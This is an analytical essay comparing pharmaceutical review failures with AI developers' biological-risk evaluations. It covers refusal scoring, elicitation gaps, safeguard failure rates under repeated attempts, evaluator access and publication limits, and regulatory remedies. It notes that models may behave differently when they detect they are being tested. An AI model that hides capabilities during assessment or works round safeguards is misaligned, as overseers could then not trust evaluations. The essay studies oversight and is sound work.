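OpenAI also gave testers a version of its next model without these learned refusals. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, this variant set a record on one security-related task and succeeded in most attempts, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright. NIBSC found a similar contrast when it dried TGN1412 onto plastic, except that OpenAI supplied the more revealing test system on purpose. SecureBio judged that the variant's method would be inconvenient in practice, so the record alone doesn't show a serious threat.

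The launch version's refusal was also useful evidence, because it showed what an ordinary user would get as long as the refusals held. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards separately. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biological questions and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Developers need both kinds of test, because a weak model and a capable model that refuses can get the same score, but only the capable one becomes dangerous if someone bypasses its safeguards.

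RAND, a research organisation, had less control over the models it tested. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) examined whether seven models could choose and operate specialised biology software. Six of the seven scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about which program performs a given function. When the questions described a biological project, many scores fell to between about 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse.

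The researchers then asked the models to operate two programs, with ten attempts at each version of a task. They expected Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models, but these two "could not be adequately tested" on the first program because refusals or filters stopped most attempts. On the second program, both generally did well when the task involved a harmless protein but were blocked again when it involved a viral one. In this case, the test system worked worst for strong models on sensitive subjects, which a risk assessment most needs to examine.

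The second program's test also had a low ceiling. Models that anyone can download did about as well as the best closed ones, but Lee and colleagues warn that the test covered only basic operations and could not have shown a gap in more advanced design. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

Weak elicitation can hide a model's ability even when the model does not refuse requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not drawing out the models' full ability. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. METR notes that such trials measure the users' skill as well as the model's, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make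 a new model more useful.

Testing a model alone can underestimate what it could do with a person's help. The RAND researchers found that many failures each came from a single mistake in handling data, and thought that a person who checked the work and asked questions could have corrected many of them. They also gave the models progressively more biological detail, which sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse, so a tester cannot assume that a longer prompt will show a model's full ability.

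An assessment could also miss dangerous abilities by testing an AI model without tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* argues that an AI agent and a biology program may together have abilities that do not appear when developers test them separately. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, where earlier models could only explain the steps. A test that allows only conversation would miss this. SecureBio and RAND both avoided the error by using agent tests, but a developer that relies on questions alone could still make it.

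Testers may also have too little time. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5, and its three experts spent a combined total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round its refusals. A week is long enough to run a benchmark many times, but is unlikely to reveal a weakness that takes users months to find. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, so it may behave well in an assessment but not in ordinary use.

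### Which answers to count

Merck's choice of which deaths to count changed how dangerous rofecoxib looked in the Alzheimer's trials. In an AI test, the equivalent choice is often what to do with refusals. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, refuses 40, and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its score depends on what the tester wants to know:

| What the tester wants to know | Calculation | Score |
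|---|---|---|
| How often does the model give a correct answer? | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| How often is it right when it answers? | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% |
| What could it score if it never refused? | Between 45 ÷ 100 and 85 ÷ 100 | 45% to 85% |

The 75% is a good estimate of the model's full ability only if the refused questions were about as hard for it as the others. They may have been harder, because models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, which are often specialised. The choice of how to count refusals can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold for concern. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) proposes a threshold of 50% correct answers on one of its protein tests. The invented model would reach that threshold by one count but not by the other.

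Real scores can differ even more depending on how refusals are counted. On one of SecureBio's question sets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score is below 10%. If they are excluded, it scored higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which got 64.7% and hardly ever refused. Claude Opus 4 could therefore rank near the bottom or near the top, and the higher rank would depend on less than a tenth of the questions. SecureBio reports how often each model refused and, for its agent tests, gives scores by both methods.

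Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of long virology problems. That is a fair measure of what a user would have received, but it may understate what the models could do.

In the Active Site trial, the statistical significance of one result depends on which people are counted. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which included everyone assigned to a group and counted dropouts as failures, 68.8% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025).

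Medical researchers usually trust the intention-to-treat result more, because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave. For misuse, however, the comparison among those who stayed may be more relevant, since someone determined to do harm would be less likely to give up. Almost equal numbers dropped out of the two groups, which is mildly reassuring. But cell growth was only one of several tasks, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

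Hong and colleagues published both comparisons. They also lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial but before learning which participants had used AI models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

An assessment can also miss a danger if its rule for declaring one is too demanding. Gupta and colleagues counted a model's help as material only if it improved both plans that people wrote from scratch and plans they had already drafted without it. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale. Setting such rules in advance stops a developer from changing the threshold later. But under this rule, a model that greatly helped people start a plan and did little to improve an existing draft would pass as safe.

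These studies show that the choice of what to count can change a result, but not that a developer has chosen a count because it made a model look safer. A developer could do so, and an outsider who sees a single score without the number of refusals could not tell.

### Small studies that nobody combines

Four invented uplift studies show how a real effect can go unnoticed. Each one gives 50 people an AI model and 50 people only the internet, and six people succeed with the model against three without it. The ***z* value** is the difference between the two success rates divided by the amount by which such differences typically vary through chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For one study, with an overall success rate of 9%, it is:

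*z* = 0.06 ÷ √(0.09 × 0.91 × 2/50) ≈ 1.0

With all four studies together, the 50 becomes 200, and *z* doubles to about 2.1.

| Studies included | With the model | Without it | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 2.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 1.0 |
| All four | 24 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 2.0 (1.03 to 3.9) | 2.1 |
| The four, plus two with three successes in each group | 30 of 300 | 18 of 300 | 1.7 (0.95 to 2.9) | 1.8 |

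If four developers each ran one of these studies, each could truthfully report no significant effect, even though together they had fairly good evidence that the model doubled the success rate. But the last row shows that the combined result would look more convincing than it should if two more studies had found no difference and nobody had published them.

Adding the totals works here only because the groups are all the same size, unlike those in the rosiglitazone trials.

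Real studies would also have to be similar enough to combine, and many are not. Gupta and colleagues found that existing studies differ in how they define non-experts, which stages of misuse they cover and how they score plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use "uplift" to mean any improvement in human performance, while others use it to mean an increase in the ability to do harm. The guidelines recommend that researchers instead name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison.

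In 2025 Epoch AI found that outsiders rarely knew how one developer's model would do on another developer's private tests. SecureBio has since filled part of that gap with a public dashboard, described in "Introducing SecureBio's 'Trends in Biology' AI Benchmarks Dashboard". The dashboard covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, and merges scores into one index. This makes the growth in models' biological knowledge easier to see, but an average of benchmark scores is still a proxy and does not show whether the models help people do more in a laboratory.

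The error is only a possibility for uplift studies. The few published studies differ too much for a simple combined estimate, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reasonably describes the laboratory trial and the computer study separately. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they hold several small unpublished studies that would be more alarming if considered together.

### Clearing a new model on old results

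In Rennes, the companies chose the 50 mg dose of BIA 10-2474 before they had the blood results from the 20 mg group. An AI developer does something similar if it releases a new model based on tests of an earlier one.

OpenAI has done this openly, though not for biological risk. In June 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research made by giving GPT-5.5 extra training. OpenAI retested the model's biological abilities. But for the risk that it could help improve AI systems, OpenAI relied on its earlier finding that GPT-5.5 fell below the threshold for concern, because the extra training data was unrelated to that ability. This argument is reasonable for a small, well-understood change. It would be much weaker for a model trained from scratch, or for an ability close to the subject of the new training.

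An old result is also safer to reuse when it was alarming than when it was reassuring. When OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it again treated the model as highly capable in biology and kept the existing safeguards. If the update had made the model weaker, those safeguards would have been stricter than necessary. But a mistake in reusing a finding that a model is harmless leaves people without protection.

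Products can change while their names stay the same, so even a recent test may describe a different version. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 53.2% on a test of rare biological knowledge. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. It is unclear from the published figures whether the difference comes from the version or from the way SecureBio ran the test. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that the version of Grok 4.6 in public use in 2026 did much better on its test of refusals than versions it had tested earlier. An update could also weaken a safeguard. The developer, xAI, reported that Grok 4.6 was materially better at biological work than the earlier models it had tested, so findings about those models would have understated its abilities.

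The results of laboratory trials go out of date especially quickly. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. According to METR, four leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants could use the newest only in the last days. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster benchmark tests are still a good guide.

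Under that plan, companies would release models before the relevant trial had ended. According to the post, this is acceptable only if the company can reverse the decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Anyone who cites the 2025 trial as evidence that current models are safe is making the old-data error. The researchers also say that their results are not an estimate of the worst case.

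### Where the comparison with drugs weakens

A drug has no opponent. A patient's body does not search for the dose that will do the most damage, but someone who wants to misuse an AI model can rephrase a request, switch to another model, or keep trying. Averages are therefore less informative than they are in medicine. Suppose that a safeguard fails once in every 100 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance, someone who tries 100 times will get through with a probability of:

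1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A 1% failure rate is much less reassuring against someone who keeps trying than as the rate of a side effect, even though real attempts are not independent and a company may notice the pattern and close the account.

Misuse also has to get past more obstacles than a side effect, which little can prevent once a patient has swallowed the pill. OpenAI argues that severe biological harm requires a chain of successful steps, and says it has placed safeguards along that chain, including automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. A person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A model could therefore double the chance of success at one step and add almost nothing to the overall risk if another step remained nearly impossible, but help with the one step that had been stopping people could increase it substantially.

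The second difference is that researchers cannot measure the harm by counting injuries. Biological attacks are very rare, and no ethical study could cause one to measure a model's effect. The APPROVe trial replaced stand-in measures with the real outcome for rofecoxib, but assessors of AI models cannot expect to do the same by waiting for better data. A year without an attack would also be weak evidence that a model was safe, because most years before AI models existed had no such attack either.

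Regulators assessing AI and biological risk also cannot learn from a slow build-up of smaller harms like rosiglitazone's fluid retention. Misuse attempts that a company detects could partly substitute for this evidence, but their number depends on how hard the company looks, just as the number of side effect reports depends on whether doctors file them. People who try to cause harm also have a reason to hide.

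The third difference is that AI models change quickly. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could pool its trials and get a steadily more precise answer about one product. A combined analysis of AI trials from 2025 and 2026 would average the effects of different models, and the result might not describe any model still in use. Novices with another year of chatbot experience may also get more help from the same system.

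But software is easier to test and correct than a drug. A tester can run the same model thousands of times, remove its refusals, add tools and compare the results without injuring anyone, whereas nobody could have given TGN1412 to the same man a hundred times under different conditions. OpenAI says it is continuing to test GPT-5.6's safeguards while people use it. If a test finds a weakness, the company can change the model for all users at once, whereas a new warning on a drug label works only if doctors read it.

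## How the institutional errors could recur in assessments of AI and biological risk

A developer can repair a model in days, but only if the person who finds a fault can tell the person who decides on the release. That communication failed in several of the drug reviews, and most of the reviews' weaknesses have a counterpart in how companies now check models for biological risk. There is less evidence here than for the analytic errors because companies publish little about how they reach their decisions. Outsiders know more about what the rules allow than about what anyone has done under them.

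### Who checks a model, and who decides

The developer does most of the testing and writes the model report, but it may also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own tests on an early version of the model. Others review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating its experiments. Individual specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version that answers any request, to try on biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

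SecureBio, the nonprofit that spent about a week testing GPT-5.5, has since had more time to test a newer model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. OpenAI supplied versions with the full safeguards planned for customers, a version without the filters that screen conversations for biological content, and a version with no biological safeguards.

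Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (both called AI Safety Institutes until 2025) also test models, by agreement with the developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors of its o3 model early versions as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI includes outside findings in its model reports "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings appear.

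None of these reviewers can stop a release. In the United States and Britain, the developer weighs the findings and decides whether to release, so it acts as both sponsor and regulator.

### Getting a warning to the person who decides

A specialist's warning worked in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tests whether models refuse to help people evade biosecurity screening. An early version of Astra without the conversation filters rarely refused, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected the public even without the update, but they would have been almost the only protection.

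OpenAI supplied its updated versions a week after the first findings, whereas the FDA and Merck took two years to change a label. Still, the updated versions got their perfect score on the same test that had exposed the fault. A perfect score on requests that OpenAI had no reason to expect would be more convincing.

SecureBio also reported directly to OpenAI and could publish. A biologist employed by a developer has neither advantage. The biologist's doubt may pass through a risk team, a summary for executives and a public model report, and each writer has to leave something out. In Rennes, according to the leaked document, a warning about the nervous system was lost in a single step between two assessors. None of the published assessments shows that an AI company has lost a biological warning this way, but a model report that gives only an agreed conclusion would not reveal such a loss.

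### Permission to test and permission to publish

The FDA could not recount the heart attacks in the RECORD trial because it held only part of the records. An evaluator of AI systems also depends on the company under review for access and for permission to publish.

In 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, testers must submit publications for written approval, and results from unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists several reports that testers published after such a review. But the excerpts' wording would also allow OpenAI to block an accurate report that it disliked.

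SecureBio's published rules give developers much less control. SecureBio chooses its methods, controls the analysis and writes its own report. Developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but the rules don't let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biological detail, which it identifies using a fixed set of topics or advice from academics, civil society and governments. If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

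SecureBio's conflict-of-interest rules allow some payment from companies. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and declines payment for others. It discloses whether it was paid and never accepts payment that depends on the result. To protect its tests, SecureBio bars companies from training models on them and gives companies only summary scores. It also keeps some tasks entirely private, so that a model that does much better on the shared tasks will arouse suspicion.

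These rules bind SecureBio but not the developers. It asks for model versions without safeguards but cannot compel developers to supply them. It promises to say in its public report if it gets too little access, so readers will at least know not to mistake a limited test for a clean result.

Even a reviewer with no raw data can write a useful critique, as long as readers know its limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to act against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the company's reasoning but not the records behind it. European regulators were in a similar position when they worked from GSK's summaries of RECORD. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of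 it, but did neither.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, but that evaluators could examine this material and report their conclusions.

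According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people METR sent to Anthropic can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it also decides whether a particular fact belongs in one of them.

The first big assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld but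 have to trust METR about what it contains.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers, Transluce studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table sets out the terms of three of the arrangements:

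| Team | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can redact material in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
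| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs | No results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information |

Critics objected most to the limits on talking with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She complained that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

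Apollo Research also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This keeps gossip out of a report, but it could also keep out early doubts that nobody has yet turned into a formal finding. Many of the doubts in the drug cases were of this kind. Apollo Research can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo Research's work as an essential part of the agreement.

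These arrangements largely leave out biology. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's published work on Anthropic has dealt with alignment and the speed of AI research. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

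AI companies mainly give the evaluators who know the most biology a model to test, while giving the deepest access to company records to people who study other dangers. SecureBio can test what a model can do, but without the company's records it could not check whether an internal uplift study had excluded participants who did unusually well. The committee that reviewed TGN1412 lacked a statistician. For AI, the necessary experts exist, but the companies have not given them access to the records.

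Evaluators may also be paid by the companies they assess. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for this work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards. Faculty had earlier helped Anthropic build a test of computational biology, so it has relevant skill but also an existing business relationship with Anthropic. GSK also paid for the Duke review of RECORD. Such payment doesn't make a finding wrong, but it is one reason to doubt it, and Transluce removed that reason by refusing payment from OpenAI.

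### When meeting a framework passes for safety

The Rennes trial complied with rules that were lax. AI developers face a stronger temptation to rely on lax rules, because each one writes its own safety framework and is usually the first to judge whether a model meets it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that even the judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold is open to dispute. METR had a private version of the company's report and extensive other data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's own framework. These conclusions can both be right, since an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. A reader told only that a model was below its threshold would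 not have known about the disagreement. The review concerned automated research, but biological thresholds depend on similar judgements.

A company can also keep one promise and fall short of another, so a reviewer who checks only the first would record a success. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the programme, but argues that it does not meet Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

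### Reports that outsiders cannot compare

Several independent experts and organisations have tried to make model reports comparable. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It contains 28 criteria in six groups:

- what danger the test concerns, and which result would raise or remove concern
- how many questions it has, and who or what marks the answers
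- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its ability
- the scores and their uncertainty
- how people did on the same test
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models released that spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions under which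 the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer of the criteria than the combined figures suggest. The best-described test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. The Gemini report gave the uncertainty of its score but not how human experts had done, while the other two gave the experts' results but not the uncertainty.

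Missing detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. On that version, o3 seemed no better than the earlier o1, since both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format, but readers could not have known how much it mattered, partly because SecureBio published its recommended method later.

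The comparison is limited because Reed and colleagues had helped to write the standard they applied, and they chose companies that already disclosed more than most. They also think reporting has since become more detailed. The most important limit is that STREAM measures how completely a developer describes a test, and even a complete description does not show that the test was good.

The reporting tiers proposed by the Frontier Model Forum would keep some information confidential. They reserve detailed methods for trusted experts, and withhold training data and private test sets even from most of those experts. For some items, the tier depends on the result. If a test reveals an exploitable weakness, the details stay private until the developer fixes it or a set time passes, such as 12 months.

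Withholding the details of dangerous findings is sensible, but it can bias the public evidence. Some experts want fuller publication when a test finds nothing, while a developer that finds a dangerous ability may publish little more than an overall level of risk. Reassuring results will then tend to be published in full and alarming ones with almost no detail, so anyone who combines the public studies will underestimate the risk. A public register that listed every completed study, but not its results, would at least show how many were missing from the public evidence.

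Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two approaches. A company that cannot publish its elicitation methods could show them to an independent expert, who would state publicly whether they followed good practice. STREAM already gives credit for such statements when secrecy is justified.

Outsiders can also compare products directly, without access to company files. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biological prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most results stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Model reports describe safeguards only at launch, so repeated tests could catch later changes, which drug regulators were slow to act on. However, these tests measure refusals,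 not what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

### Remedies and what they would cost

The drug cases suggest giving a second team access to the raw data. Thomas Marciniak found missing events in RECORD only because he opened the case records. But a second team helps much less if it repeats the same tests. NIBSC found the danger of TGN1412 only after changing the test. If two teams each miss 30 of every 100 dangerous abilities and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss only 9 (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But if the usual tests cannot show 15 of the 30 that the first team misses, a second team using those tests would miss all 15 and about 3 of the others, so both would miss about 18.

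The second team therefore needs freedom to choose its methods as well as the records. Adding this team would mean that more people see hazardous material, though they could work on the company's premises and devices, as the embedded evaluators do. It could also cause a substantial delay. SecureBio took 18 days from getting access to finishing its final report, and a team that began only after reading that report would have had four days before the release. Starting both teams at once would avoid most of the delay.

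A less demanding remedy would be to require a written answer to every specialist's warning about severe harm, and to send that answer to the person who decides on the release. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It trained a version for misuse to estimate the worst case, asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. In the London trial, such a rule would have made somebody at TeGenero or the MHRA explain why cytokine release, which the brochure named, did not call for a pause between dosing one volunteer and the next.

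Written answers reveal nothing to outsiders, and answering a false alarm may take only an hour. The main danger is that staff will write too many warnings or too few. Some may list every conceivable worry to protect themselves, and company lawyers may discourage others from writing anything a court could later read. Restricting the rule to severe harms would help limit excessive warnings, and sending unresolved warnings to a board committee might help when staff are reluctant to write them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already provides for sending the full, unredacted findings to such a committee.

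Pooling results would address the problem of small studies that each find nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent for giving one evaluator access across several companies when they let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report covered misaligned AI agents, but a government institute could get similar access for biological uplift studies.

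A central store of the industry's most alarming biological results would attract spies and criminals. In a safer design, modeled on the FDA's Sentinel system, each company would keep its own data, run the same analysis and share only totals. If only four companies take part, even the totals may reveal which one had the bad result. The companies would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a novice and a success, and repeated analysis of growing data would produce some false alarms. Pooling would still be worth trying for uplift studies, because most developers can't afford to run large ones.

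Stopping rules agreed before testing would limit a company's freedom to explain away a bad result. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, while Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark but did not state how the results would combine into a decision. Reed and colleagues ask companies to publish in advance what evidence would raise their estimate of risk, but not to commit to acting on it. The Rennes trial is a reason to want firmer rules, but it also shows that having a stopping rule is not enough, because the one in its protocol was far too lax.

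A strict rule would often stop harmless models. Suppose that a developer runs ten unrelated tests, and a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each one by luck. The chance that it fails at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A rule that blocked the release after one failure would soon lose support, but a pause of a few days for different testers to repeat the test would be tolerable. The rule must also name the person who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, since METR and Anthropic could disagree about that even with much the same evidence. Malicious readers could learn from published thresholds which abilities worry experts most, so a company might give the exact details to a government institute instead.

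Of these remedies, written answers offer the most protection for the least effort. They would not have revealed problems that the tests could not detect, so a second team using different methods is the better choice for finding those.

### Approval before release

All these remedies leave the final decision with the developer, which some members of the US Congress want to change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to drug regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act,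 still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Daniel Carpenter, who has studied the FDA's power to require experiments and veto products, doubts that simply copying this system would suit AI. Developers retrain models and customers add tools to them, so it is unclear what a regulator would be approving. Nobody can list all the ways an advanced model might cause harm, or put reliable probabilities on them. The harm may also reach people who never used the model. Different companies may build, adapt and sell a model, so no single applicant controls the risk. Carpenter still thinks that experience with lighter rules and better tests could make approval more workable.

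His doubt about unknown harms applies less to biology than to AI in general, because assessors know roughly which outcome they fear, even if they don't know how likely it is. The difficulty of defining the product is more serious. Developers might delay repairs to weak safeguards if every update needed new approval, but if no update needed it, the approval would soon describe a model that nobody used. A regulator could require retesting after changes that affect a model's biological ability or its safeguards, but somebody would have to decide which changes qualified.

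The drug cases also suggest that a veto offers limited protection. The FDA could have rejected rofecoxib in 1999, but approved it without the larger heart study that its reviewers had called for. A more useful power for an AI regulator would be the clinical hold for lack of information. The regulator could then insist on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the raw results of an uplift study, or another two weeks to assess the model. Such holds would delay harmful models but also useful ones, including those that help scientists develop vaccines and treatments.

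Congress would also have to decide how much the regulator could publish. For years the FDA kept even its refusal letters confidential, and an AI agency would have stronger reasons for secrecy. It could still disclose whether its reviewers disagreed, which versions of the model they tested and whether redactions affected their conclusions, without revealing anything about biology.
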